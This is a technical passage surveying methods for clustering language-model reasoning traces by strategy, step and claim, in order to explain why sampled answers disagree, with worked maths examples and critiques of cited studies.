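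One of their examples leaves room for several groupings even so. A triangle has sides $AB = 9$, $BC = 12$ and $AC = 15$, and the line $CD$ bisects the angle at $C$ and meets $AB$ at $D$. The problem asks for the length of $CD$. A small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, answered correctly in six of 32 attempts. All six correct traces first use the angle bisector theorem to find that $AD = 5$ and $DB = 4$. Four of them then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector:

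$$CD^2 = 15 \cdot 12\left(1 - \frac{9^2}{(15+12)^2}\right) = 160, \qquad CD = 4\sqrt{10}.$$

The fifth uses Stewart's theorem, which relates the sides of a triangle to a line from one corner to the opposite side. The sixth uses the law of cosines.

If the theorem used in the last step defines the strategy, there are three strategies. But the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so someone could reasonably count two. And since all six traces divide $AB$ in the same way and then calculate $CD$, someone interested only in the overall plan could count one.

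The four procedures would probably not all group the traces in this case the same way. Orney and colleagues put two traces together only if they share both a macro-strategy (the overall framework) and a micro-strategy (the method used at each key step), which makes three groups more likely. Hu and colleagues tell the judge to ignore differences in sub-steps, which makes a single group more likely.

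Other cases are easier. In one of the competition problems that *FlowBalance* used, the opposite edges of a tetrahedron are equal in pairs, with lengths $\sqrt{41}$, $\sqrt{80}$ and $\sqrt{89}$. Some traces calculate the volume with the Cayley–Menger determinant, which needs only the edge lengths. Others use the fact that 41, 80 and 89 are the sums of the squares of 4, 5 and 8 taken two at a time. The tetrahedron therefore fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box, with each edge a diagonal of one of the box's faces, and these traces calculate the volume from the coordinates of the corners. Both methods give $160/3$, but they have so little in common that all four rules would probably separate them.

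Hu and colleagues also vary the rule by subject. Their physics prompt gives an example in which conservation of energy, Newton's second law and Lagrangian mechanics (which derives motion from kinetic and potential energy) count as three strategies, but a different choice of coordinates does not count as a new one. Their medical prompt has the judge devise its own classification from what the solutions most fundamentally share. Such a classification is workable when the only aim is to compare eight attempts at one problem, but it makes comparisons between problems unreliable because the judge may divide the traces finely on one problem and coarsely on the next.

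### Wrong traces and slips

A procedure for explaining disagreement has to include wrong traces, and it has to keep a trace with a slip in the same group as successful traces that use the same strategy. Orney and colleagues do both. One of the worked examples in their prompt asks for the smallest solution of $|5x - 1| = |3x + 2|$. Three traces split the equation into two cases:

$$5x - 1 = 3x + 2 \quad \text{or} \quad 5x - 1 = -(3x + 2).$$

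The second case gives the right answer, $x = -\tfrac{1}{8}$. One of the three traces makes an arithmetic error there and answers 0, but all three are still in one group. A trace that removes the absolute values by squaring both sides is in a different group, although it gets the right answer. In another example, the problem is to find the least common multiple of 72 and 96. One trace finds the right prime factors but multiplies them to get 276 instead of 288, and it is grouped with a correct trace that uses prime factors.

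The rule covers arithmetic errors but not other slips, such as forgetting the leading zero in the base-16 problem. To study disagreement, researchers would need to add an instruction for these other slips, preferably with examples.

Orney and colleagues also reserve a group, numbered 100, for gibberish, irrelevant text, guesses without reasoning and attempts to solve the problem by writing code. This group does not count towards variety, because models sometimes began to guess or write nonsense during training. If the judge counted each new kind of nonsense as a strategy, a model could raise its score without learning any mathematics.

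A separate group for guesses also helps explain disagreement, as long as the analyst doesn't then ignore it, because guesses may account for many of the differing answers. Code fits poorly in this group, since a program that tests possible values of $x$ is following a method. The group can also contain correct answers. In the least common multiple example, it includes a trace that reaches 288 and then repeats it several times.

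The other procedures provide less information about errors. *FlowBalance* assigns wrong traces to strategies but reports results only for correct ones. Lee and colleagues exclude traces with wrong answers from the start. This does not remove every false statement, since two of the six correct solutions to the triangle problem put the right angle at $A$, when it is at $B$. Neither solution uses this error later, so it does not affect the answer.

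### When the judge can see the answers

Hu and colleagues and Orney and colleagues both give the judge complete traces, including the final answers. Orney and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore the answers, but it may not do so. If two traces end in different answers, the judge may take that as a sign that their methods differ. The groups would then partly reflect the answers that the researcher wants to explain.

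Suppose that, of 100 traces on the base-16 problem, half convert to decimal and half count digits, and that 30% of each half wrongly answer 20. Strategy then has no effect on the answer. The table compares the correct grouping with two that a judge might produce after seeing the answers.

| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| By actual strategy | 35 answer 19, 15 answer 20 | 35 answer 19, 15 answer 20 |
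| With 10 wrong conversion traces misplaced | 35 answer 19, 5 answer 20 | 35 answer 19, 25 answer 20 |
| Entirely by answer | 70 answer 19 | 30 answer 20 |

In the last row, strategy seems to explain all of the disagreement, but only because the groups match the answers exactly. The middle row is more worrying because it looks plausible. The error rate is 12.5% in the first group and about 42% in the second. Ten misplaced traces out of 100 created that whole difference, but an analyst would conclude from it that counting is more than three times as error-prone as converting.

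This matters less for the researchers' purposes, and it cannot happen in Lee and colleagues' procedure, which includes only correct solutions.

Deleting a trace's last line may not hide its answer, because the answer can appear earlier. A trace that counts digits, for example, may contain "5 × 4 = 20" well before its conclusion. Deleting every number would remove evidence of the method, such as the 419,430 that identifies a conversion to decimal. The summaries in *FlowBalance* are a better starting point because they have no separate entry for the final answer, but they do have an entry for how a wrong attempt failed. If that entry reaches the second-stage judge, it reveals which traces were wrong, even though the researchers withhold the correctness labels.

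To test whether the judge uses final answers to group traces, researchers could give it the same traces twice, swapping some of the final answers the second time. If the groups change, the judge is using the answers. A strong association between strategy and answer is not enough to show this, because some strategies fail more often than others.

Sometimes researchers group by answer on purpose. Orney and colleagues asked a model for any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$. Infinitely many pairs are correct, including $x = 1$, $y = 11$, and they counted each different pair as a separate group. This is a sensible way to measure variety, but it doesn't show why the answers differ.

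### Expected coverage

The number of strategies in a sample depends partly on its size, since a hundred traces will usually include more strategies than ten. Lee and colleagues therefore use expected coverage, the average number of distinct strategies in a random sample of $N$ correct traces:

$$\mathrm{cov}_x(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of groups in } S\big], \qquad |S| = N,$$

where $x$ is the problem and $S$ is the sample. To estimate it, they collect a larger number $M$ of correct traces and have the judge sort them into $k$ groups of sizes $n_1, \ldots, n_k$. A sample of $N$ traces misses group $i$ only if all $N$ come from the $M - n_i$ traces outside it. The probability of this is

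$$q_i = \binom{M-n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

Group $i$ therefore appears with probability $1 - q_i$, and the estimate of expected coverage is the total of these probabilities:

$$(1 - q_1) + (1 - q_2) + \cdots + (1 - q_k).$$

The six solutions to the triangle problem make a small example. If they form three groups, of sizes 4, 1 and 1, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose three solutions. Every choice includes at least one from the group of four, because there are only two solutions outside it. Each single solution is missing from $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ of the 20 choices, so it appears with probability 0.5. The expected coverage is

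$$1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.$$

Three groups of two would give 2.4, so coverage is higher when a model spreads its attempts more evenly. Coverage also depends on the grouping rule. If the judge treats Stewart's theorem and the bisector formula as one strategy, the same traces form groups of five and one, and coverage falls to 1.5. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same rule.

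*FlowBalance* reports a related measure, Simpson diversity. If $p_i$ is the share of correct traces in group $i$, it is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

the probability that two random correct traces use different strategies. A sample of two contains one strategy if they match and two if they differ, so its expected coverage is $1 + D$. The model trained with the *FlowBalance* method had a diversity of 0.219, compared with 0.102 for one trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Two correct traces on the same problem therefore covered about 1.2 strategies on average with the first model and 1.1 with the second. This was a single training run of each method, and the paper acknowledges that the grouping is partly subjective.

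Lee and colleagues used samples of 16 to measure how training affects variety. The small model Qwen2.5-3B covered 2.30 strategies on average before training with GRPO and 1.79 afterwards. With a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the averages were similar, at 2.13 and 1.79. After training, the model's accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems rose from 15% to 28%.

They had selected problems that could be solved in several ways. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, and they kept the problem only if at least three were distinct and a small model could use them to reach the right answer. Even so, 16 correct traces from the original model covered only 2.3 strategies on average. The filter kept 49% of a set of olympiad problems and 33% of the MATH training set, but only 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Different strategies are therefore unlikely to explain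 much of the disagreement on simple word problems.

### Strategies in computer programs

Programming offers a useful comparison because large numbers of people have solved the same problems and tests can check whether each program works. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, built a set of 7,623 programming problems, each with two correct human solutions that use different algorithms. They label each program at three levels:

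- its paradigm, or general approach, such as simulating a process step by step (13 labels)
- the techniques it uses, such as binary lifting, which makes long jumps by combining jumps whose lengths are powers of two (64 labels)
- its data structures, such as an array or a matrix (22 labels).

These levels make explicit how large a difference must be to count as a different strategy. The two solutions have different paradigms in 3,276 problems. In another 2,000 they share a paradigm but use different techniques, and in 1,672 they differ only in their data structures. In the remaining 675 problems, all the labels match, although judge models had classified the algorithms as different. Either the labels miss some real differences or the judges sometimes separate programs that are essentially the same.

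Jangra and Muresan had too many programs, about 1.6 million, to have a judge compare every pair, so they filtered them first. From a typical 185 solutions per problem, they chose up to 16 that were unlike one another, using an embedding model built for code and a graph of how the parts of a program control and supply data to one another. They added five random solutions as a control. Two judge models then compared the three least similar pairs, and a third judge broke ties.

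To compare people with models, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct algorithms a set of programs contains without sorting them into groups. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every two programs. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

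Ten identical programs score 1. Two groups of five identical programs, with no similarity between the groups, have two eigenvalues of 0.5 and score 2. To measure similarity, Jangra and Muresan trained the embedding model on 14,195 pairs of programs that the judges had labelled, so the score still depends on what the judges consider a different algorithm.

The study sampled 50 programs from each of 24 models on 1,000 problems. Human solutions scored 14.27 for variety on average, while the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Repeatedly asking a model for a solution unlike its previous ones increased variety much more than raising the temperature did. With this method, Gemma-4-31B reached 70.5% of the human score on the 412 problems where the model and the humans each had at least 25 correct programs.

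The human programs came from many people, so combining programs from all 24 models gives a fairer comparison than sampling one model repeatedly, but this raised the score only to 6.69. The models also tended to favour whichever of the two human solutions was more popular with people (correlation 0.695). Different models therefore seem to favour many of the same algorithms.

Jangra and Muresan also tested how often ten programs from a model included both human strategies. When the two strategies differed in paradigm, ordinary sampling from Gemma-4-31B produced both on 28% of problems, and asking for different solutions raised this to 61%. Ten programs by other people included both on 70%. Models fell furthest behind people on the finest distinctions, where the human solutions differed only in their data structures. Ordinary sampling then produced both strategies on 10% of problems and asking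 for different solutions on 23%, while ten programs by other people included both on 80%.

The models could use some of the missing strategies but rarely chose them. When Jangra and Muresan named a paradigm that a model did not normally use on a problem, the share of its programs that used that paradigm rose from 15% to 35%. Repeated sampling therefore shows which strategies a model prefers, but it can miss others that it can use.

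## Grouping by recurring steps and intermediate results

Grouping whole traces by strategy can show that one strategy goes with wrong answers, but not where in a trace the reasoning goes wrong. Two traces may share twenty steps and differ in one. To find that step, researchers cut the traces into pieces and group those instead. Riya Tyagi, Daria Ivanova, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda developed two ways to do this in *Global CoT analysis*, the Alignment Forum post that examined many traces on the base-16 problem. Semantic step clustering groups short pieces that mean the same thing. Algorithmic step clustering labels longer stretches by the strategy the model is using at that point.

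### From traces to a graph

For semantic step clustering, Tyagi and colleagues sample 1,000 traces from one model on one prompt. A program cuts each trace into steps, which they call chunks, using handwritten rules. They preferred chunks to sentences because one sentence can combine several ideas, but cutting at sentences later worked about as well.

They then embed the chunks and cluster similar ones. "So product divisible by 2" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously" should end up in the same cluster. Each cluster becomes a node in a graph, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a chunk from the second directly follows a chunk from the first in some trace. Each trace is therefore a path through the graph that ends at an answer.

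On the six test prompts, a trace had 316 tokens on average but passed through only 33 nodes, and the graphs took up 35 times less space than the original text. The traces clearly repeat one another a great deal. But the graphs are hard to read. When the researchers drew one from 100 traces on a puzzle about siblings, they saw no obvious structure.

The same puzzle illustrates what such a graph might reveal. Every brother has twice as many sisters as brothers, and every sister has one fewer brother than sisters. With $b$ brothers and $s$ sisters,

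$$s = 2(b - 1), \qquad b = (s - 1) - 1,$$

so there are 4 brothers and 6 sisters, or 10 siblings. The most common wrong answer was 7. One way to get it is to forget that a sister does not count herself, which turns the second equation into $b = s - 1$ and gives 3 brothers and 4 sisters. A trace that does this sets up two equations and solves them, just as a correct trace does, so a judge comparing methods would probably group the two together. In a graph of steps, the wrong trace would pass through a node for $b = s - 1$ that the correct trace avoids.

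### Semantic drift

The first version of the method merged any two chunks with similar enough embeddings, then any two clusters that GPT-4o mini judged to belong together. This produced large clusters of unrelated ideas. Tyagi and colleagues call the problem semantic drift and compare it to a word ladder, a puzzle in which the player changes one letter at a time. In the ladder CAT, COT, COG, DOG, each word shares two letters with the one before, but CAT and DOG share none.

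The same thing can happen with embeddings. Suppose that chunks A, B and C have embeddings that point in directions 0°, 35° and 70° from a fixed line. The cosine similarity is 0.82 between A and B, 0.82 between B and C, and only 0.34 between A and C. Once A and B are in one cluster, whether C joins them depends on the merging rule:

| Rule for adding C to the cluster of A and B | Similarity used | Threshold | Result |
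|---|---|---|---|
| One similar pair is enough | 0.82 | 0.75 | C joins |
| The average over all pairs must be high | 0.58 | 0.55 | C joins |
| Every pair must be similar | 0.34 | 0.75 | C stays out |

Tyagi and colleagues adopted the rule in the last row. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses the rule in the middle row and relies on a judge model to check the resulting clusters.

Because every pair in a cluster must be similar, a step that models phrase in many ways may end up in several clusters. The choice to put B with A is also arbitrary, since B is just as close to C. The second stage is meant to fix these problems. GPT-4o mini reads a few chunks from each pair of clusters whose average similarity is above 0.75 and decides whether to merge the clusters. The researchers treat each decision to merge as a link between two clusters and use the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely connected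 groups in a network, to keep only groups with at least half of all possible links.

Suppose five clusters form a row and the judge links only neighbours. They have 4 of the 10 possible links, so they do not all merge. But a row of three has 2 of its 3 possible links and could merge even if the judge rates the two ends as different. The second stage therefore limits drift but does not rule it out. The researchers tried requiring the judge to approve every pair and found that too strict.

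Another way to build a graph is to merge partial traces instead of single steps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of all the steps so far and treats two partial traces as the same state if their averages have a similarity of at least 0.85 to 0.90. This keeps some information about earlier steps, which a graph of single steps loses. But averaging hides small differences in long traces. If two traces share nine of their first ten steps, and the embeddings of different steps are all at right angles, their averages have a similarity of 0.9. Embeddings of real steps on one problem are usually more alike, so the similarity would be higher. The method could therefore merge the two traces even if only one of them forgets the leading zero.

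Joshi and colleagues also label some wrong traces "near-misses" if they follow the same plan as a correct trace and match at least 70% of its intermediate quantities and operations. A near-miss resembles a slip, but they don't test whether the error recurs. They describe the values in their summary table as simulated, so their method is more useful than their figures.

### Predicting the answer from a partial trace

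Clusters can look sensible and still carry no information about the answer. To test for this, Tyagi and colleagues used the graph to predict how often a model would reach the right answer from a given prefix, or beginning, of a trace. They made about 100 prefixes per problem, each by picking a trace at random and cutting it at a random chunk. They then had the model continue from each prefix 150 times and measured the share of continuations that reached the right answer. With 150 continuations, the standard error of this share is at most about 4 percentage points.

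They developed the prediction method on one competition problem and tested it on six handwritten puzzles, including the bagel puzzle. In another, the solver must work out how many of seven 3 × 1 × 1 waffles someone must eat so that the rest fit in a 2 × 2 × 4 box without breaking. The right answer is 3, because waffles fit only along the side of length 4, and there is room for only four side by side. Comparing the box's volume of 16 with each waffle's volume of 3 wrongly suggests that five would fit and that the answer is 2. If a prefix already includes this comparison, other traces that include it should be a good guide to how the prefix will end.

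The prediction works as follows:

1. The program turns the prefix into a sequence of $L$ nodes by matching its chunks to the existing clusters.
2. It slides a window of $L$ nodes along each of the 1,000 traces. In each window, it finds the longest sequence of nodes that also occurs in the prefix in the same order, allowing gaps.
3. It scores the match by adding up a weight for each node in it, and the best window gives the trace its score.
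4. It takes the 20 traces with the highest scores and averages their outcomes, giving higher-scoring traces more influence.

The weight of a node $v$ is $1 - H(v)$, where $H(v)$ is the entropy, in bits, of right and wrong answers among the traces that pass through it. If half of those traces are right, the entropy is 1 and the node counts for nothing. If 90% are right, the entropy is 0.47 and the weight is 0.53. The score of a trace $r$ and the predicted share of correct answers are

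$$S(r) = \max_{W} \sum_{v \in M(W)} \big(1 - H(v)\big), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{r} S(r)\, c(r)}{\sum_{r} S(r)},$$

where $W$ is a window, $M(W)$ is the set of matched nodes in it, and $c(r)$ is 1 if the trace is correct and 0 if it isn't. The sums for $\hat{p}$ run over the top 20 traces.

Tyagi and colleagues compared this with five other methods. In two, Gemini 3 Pro made the prediction from the problem and the prefix, either with no other traces or with 20 examples. The other three also looked for similar traces, but without clusters, by directly comparing embeddings of whole texts, sentences and chunks respectively. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

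The graph had the lowest average error across the six puzzles, about the same as Gemini with 20 examples. But the task was hard for every method. Always guessing 50% gave a lower error than Gemini without examples and all three methods without clusters. Those three methods predicted between 30% and 50% for most prefixes, and a guess of 40% has a larger error than a guess of 50% when nearly every continuation is correct.

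Each method's performance depended on how settled the outcome was. When at least 90% of continuations agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong, the graph did about as well as Gemini with examples, and the methods without clusters did very badly. When the outcome was close to an even split, the graph did better than Gemini but worse than the methods without clusters, whose usual guesses happened to be about right in these cases. The graph is therefore better at detecting that a trace's outcome is nearly settled than at estimating exactly how uncertain the outcome is.

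The comparison also doesn't show that grouping by meaning is what helped. Unlike the methods without clusters, the graph method gives more weight to steps that usually precede one outcome. Giving every node the same weight made the graph's predictions much worse, so some of its advantage must come from the weights, although calculating them requires clusters. The prefixes also came from the same 1,000 traces used to build the graph, so a search could find the trace a prefix was taken from. The methods without clusters searched the same traces, so this overlap cannot easily explain the gap between them and the graph, but it could have made the graph look better against Gemini and the constant guess.

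Even so, matching Gemini with a record 35 times smaller than the traces is respectable. On the bagel puzzle, giving Gemini all 1,000 traces cost about $280 and produced a slightly larger error than giving it 20. The researchers suspected that Gemini had begun searching the traces for keywords, some too general and others too specific.

### Labelling strategies with cue words

A graph of small steps is detailed but doesn't identify the strategies. Tyagi and colleagues first asked a language model to label the strategies in each trace, but this was unreliable, and keyword matching worked better. A strong model such as Gemini 3 reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces, lists the main strategies and, for each one, gives words or phrases that occur only with that strategy. A program then searches every trace for these cues. In the base-16 problem, for example, "419,430" would be a natural cue for converting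 to decimal.

Many chunks contain no cue, so they get the label of the stretch around them. Each stretch has to last at least a couple of sentences, which stops a passing mention from counting as a change of strategy. Each trace becomes a short sequence of strategies, and the sequences together form a much smaller graph. Each arrow's thickness shows how often traces move from one strategy to another.

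To check the method, the researchers wrote prompts whose structure they knew in advance. One described a software fault with two possible causes, A and B. C and D were ways to investigate A, and E and F were ways to investigate B. The graph had the expected tree shape, with no arrows between the investigations on opposite branches. It also had arrows leading back from an investigation to the other cause, where the model had reconsidered before answering.

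The second prompt asked for the smallest value of $x^2 + y^2$ when $x + y = 10$. Several methods lead to the same key fact, that the minimum occurs when $x = y = 5$:

- Calculus: the derivative of $x^2 + (10 - x)^2$ is $4x - 20$, which is zero at $x = 5$.
- Completing the square: the sum equals $2(x - 5)^2 + 50$.
- The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: $xy$ is at most 25, and $x^2 + y^2 = 100 - 2xy$, so the sum is at least 50.

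In the graph, separate starting points converged on one shared step. A strong arrow also led from that step back to the inequality, which suggests that gpt-oss-20b, the small open model from OpenAI that wrote the traces, often used the inequality for checking.

Both checks were easy, because the first prompt named the options and told the model to choose between them, and the methods in the second have distinctive vocabularies. Neither check measures how often the program labels a stretch of text correctly. Cue words are likely to fail when a trace mentions a strategy only to reject it, or uses one without its usual vocabulary.

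The labels still revealed differences between models. In one problem, the task was to find $a^3 + b^3$ given $a + b = 7$ and $ab = 10$. One strategy is to treat $a$ and $b$ as the roots of $t^2 - 7t + 10 = 0$, which are 2 and 5, so the answer is $8 + 125 = 133$. Some gpt-oss-20b traces used this strategy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did and instead moved back and forth between two others.

### Traces that change strategy

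Tyagi and colleagues also found a pattern with six strategy changes on the same problem as the base-16 trace, which had four. Models often returned to an earlier strategy to check their work.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found much less switching, with a change of strategy in only about 6.3% of more than a million traces. The traces came from small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) working on crossword clues, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. The definition of a change was also narrower. The model had to give up its first strategy for a different one, the trace had to contain a cue such as "wait", and GPT-4o had to judge with enough confidence that the approach had changed. GPT-4o agreed well with a majority of human raters (kappa 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This definition would exclude much of the switching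 on the base-16 problem, because a trace that converts to decimal to confirm a count has not given up its first strategy.

Traces in which the model changed strategy were usually less accurate than the others. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and seldom correct it. When they prompted the models to reconsider, however, accuracy improved on the questions where the models had been most uncertain.

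Recent large models seem to switch more. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted 1.37 switches per 1,000 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.63 for GLM 5.1 and 1.84 for Kimi K2.6. The rate rose with problem difficulty for all three models, from 1.45 on the easiest level to 3.41 on the hardest for Kimi K2.6. At the overall rates, a 4,200-token trace, the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, would contain six to eight switches.

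These counts are rough because they depend on keywords. The list in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) includes "instead" and "let's try", plus "sorting" and "greedy" for programming problems. A model can write any of these words without changing its approach, so the true rates could be much lower. The paper treats its own counts of strategy switching as auxiliary evidence. But even if traces switch strategies only occasionally, someone has to decide which strategy the single label on such a trace refers to.

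Consider three hypothetical traces on the base-16 problem. The first counts digits and answers 20. The second counts to 20, converts to decimal and gets 19, then counts again, notices the leading zero and answers 19. The third converts, gets 19 and confirms it by counting. The apparent reliability of each strategy depends on the rule for choosing a label:

| Rule for the label | Labels of the three traces | Counting correct | Converting correct |
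|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy used | count, count, convert | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Last strategy used | count, count, count | 2 of 3 | no traces |
| Strategy that first gave the final answer | count, convert, convert | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

All three rules are reasonable, but they support different conclusions about counting. The last is the most useful for explaining disagreement because it separates the strategy that produced an answer from the one that confirmed it. But it doesn't show the most interesting event in the second trace, where the model found its mistake because two results conflicted.

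Keeping the whole sequence of strategies avoids choosing a single label for each trace but creates many groups. Two strategies with up to six switches allow 14 sequences, and three or four strategies allow far more. A compromise is to keep the single label and record whether the trace used a second strategy and whether the two results agreed. This would separate traces that confirm an answer from traces that change it.

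### Scoring steps by how their traces end

Once the steps are clustered, an analyst can calculate how often the traces containing each kind of step reach the right answer. Parupudi (2025), in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with traces from GPT-3.5 on 1,000 grade-school word problems, 849 of which the model answered correctly. Parupudi clustered every sentence by its embedding and had GPT-4o mini name the clusters. A cluster's correctness rate was the share of its sentences that came from traces ending in the right answer.

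All 26 sentences in a cluster about the total cost of items came from correct traces, but none of the 11 sentences in a cluster about combinations of toppings with restrictions did. Parupudi takes this as evidence that the model has mastered routine calculation but fails completely at some kinds of combinatorial reasoning.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those percentages. Each problem had only one trace, and all sentences from a trace share its outcome. At the model's overall failure rate of 15.1%, the chance that all 11 sentences about toppings would come from failed traces is about one in a billion if they came from 11 unrelated traces, but 15.1% if they came from a single long trace about one pizza. Parupudi reports the number of sentences in each cluster but not the number of traces, and the significance test treats the sentences as independent. There were also well over a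 hundred clusters, enough for several to look unusual by chance.

The clusters also combine sentences from different problems, so a low rate may mean that the model is bad at a kind of step, or that the step occurs mostly in hard problems. Pooling can also remove the content of the steps altogether. When *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clustered steps from many questions about social situations, one group was "Problem Framing", which describes the role of a step and could apply to almost any question.

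The node weights in *Global CoT analysis* use the same kind of rate but avoid these two problems, because every trace answers the same question. However, a low rate at a step doesn't mean the error is there. In the siblings puzzle, the step "3 + 4 = 7" would appear almost entirely in wrong traces, although the addition is correct and the error is in the earlier step $b = s - 1$. The earliest node where the rate drops is a better candidate, but wrong traces may also share harmless steps for some other reason. Finding the cause requires changing or resampling the step.

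Parupudi had GPT-4o mini classify the first point of failure in each wrong trace. It labelled 50% of the 151 failures as reasoning errors, 33% as calculation errors and 11% as misreadings of the problem. Parupudi notes that the accuracy of these labels needs further study. With only one trace per problem, it is also impossible to tell whether a calculation error was a slip or a systematic error.

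Comparing right and wrong traces at the same relative position is another way to see roughly where they diverge. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of facts, did this for eight models. Unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. This suggests that many failures begin early, but an average over thousands of traces cannot identify the faulty step in any single trace.

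### Answers from successive points in one trace

The intermediate results can also be a series of answers. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, generated one trace per problem with greedy decoding and cut it wherever a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" suggested a new direction. They then had the same model finish the problem once from the end of each segment. A trace with $n$ segments gave answers $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, which show how the likely outcome changed as the reasoning went on.

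They tested seven open models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Most of the intermediate answers tended to agree when a model solved a problem and fluctuated more when it failed, and their average entropy was lower for solved problems. Choosing the most common intermediate answer instead of the trace's final answer raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points, or four problems out of 30.

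It is unclear how much of this gain came from looking inside the trace, because Hammoud and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary vote over the same number of independent traces. They also limited each call to the model to 8,192 new tokens. The original trace had to finish within that limit, but a continuation from a late segment could use up to 8,192 more, so some of the improvement may come from the extra room to reason. They say that taking the most common answer never lost a correct final answer, but they also report two comparisons in which accuracy fell, by 6.7 and 3.3 points, which could happen only if some correct answers were lost.

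For locating a disagreement, the order of the answers matters more than their entropy. Suppose that eight points in a trace on the base-16 problem give

$$20, 20, 20, 19, 19, 19, 19, 19 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 19, 20, 19, 20, 19, 20, 19, 19.$$

Both series contain three 20s and five 19s, so they have the same entropy, 0.95 bits. Something in the fourth segment seems to have changed the outcome in the first series, but no single point stands out in the second.

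One random continuation per point is also too few to establish that the answer has changed. If the chance of answering 19 stays at 70% throughout the trace, two neighbouring points will still give different answers 42% of the time. Greedy continuations remove this randomness, but they show only the path the model takes when it always picks the most likely token, not how likely that path is. *Global CoT analysis* samples 150 continuations per prefix, which is enough to estimate the probability well but requires about 15,000 continuations per puzzle. Either way, the answers can locate a change only to the nearest cut in a single trace. Finding out whether other traces change at the same step requires grouping the steps as well.

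The result also depends on whether the model may keep reasoning after the cut. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives part of one model's trace to a second model and tests it both when it must answer at once and when it continues reasoning first. After counting to 20 in the base-16 problem, a model forced to answer would probably say 20, while one allowed to continue might convert to decimal and correct itself. Forcing an immediate answer measures what the trace supports so far, while letting the model continue measures where the trace is likely to end.

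Forced answers seem to change less often than strategies do. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer after every step and found that, for about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Most of the other traces changed answer only a few times, with long stable stretches between changes. The studies of switching used different models and questions, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a trace that changes strategy six times may change its answer only once, and the point where the answer changes is the first place to look for the step that separates the trace from those with a different answer.

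## Grouping by the claims traces commit to

In a graph of steps, an arrow from one step to another means only that the model wrote the second right after the first. The second may not depend on the first. For example, a trace on the base-16 problem might count to 20, remark that 66666 is a curious number, and then convert 66666 to decimal, though neither result depends on the remark.

Some researchers therefore turn traces into graphs of claims. Each node is a claim, and arrows lead to it from its premises, the claims the trace uses to justify it. In the base-16 problem, the answer 20 has two premises, that the number has five base-16 digits and that each of them stands for four binary digits. A trace that reaches the correct answer needs a third premise, that the leading zero does not count. If a program merges the claims that the two traces share, the merged graph shows the first two premises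 leading to both answers and the third leading only to the correct one. A reader can then see which premise makes the answers differ.

### From traces to shared claims

*Reasoning Consensus* builds such a graph from 12 traces per question, three from each of four small open models. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, lists the claims in each trace and labels each as a fact, a plan, a piece of reasoning or the conclusion. Facts come from the question or from common knowledge and need no premises. For every other claim, the model records a premise set, meaning the claims that together justify it. The prompt tells the model to add nothing that is not in the trace, and to replace phrases such as "option B" with what they refer to so that each claim makes sense on its own.

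The merging has three stages:

1. A program embeds the claims and clusters those with the same label. It merges two clusters if the average similarity between their members is at least 0.55.
2. It splits any cluster that contains two claims from the same trace.
3. The larger model, now acting as a judge, reads the candidates and groups those that state the same claim.

Under the judge's instructions, two statements match only if they assert the same thing about the same entities, and a claim never matches its negation. Statements with different numbers count as different claims. A general rule, such as "income in this bracket is taxed at 28%", also counts as a different claim from its application to a case, such as "Alice owes 28% on this income".

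When two traces state the same claim but justify it differently, the program keeps one node for the claim and attaches both premise sets to it. In one physics question, nine of the 12 traces chose 1/3 as the probability of a measurement. Four traces calculated it from an inner product and four from a ratio of squared lengths. The merged graph contains both calculations, so it preserves some information about strategy even though the unit of analysis is the claim.

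### Contradictory claims with similar embeddings

A threshold of 0.55 would be far too low without the judge. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) tested the embedding model that *Reasoning Consensus* uses. The model gave "Global warming is real" a higher similarity score with "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

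Embedding models learn what a word means largely from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear around the same words. A single changed word is also a small part of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about possible funding for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

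*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured the similarity between the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs. Each pair contained a correct answer and a copy in which only the key fact was different. The average similarity was 0.91.

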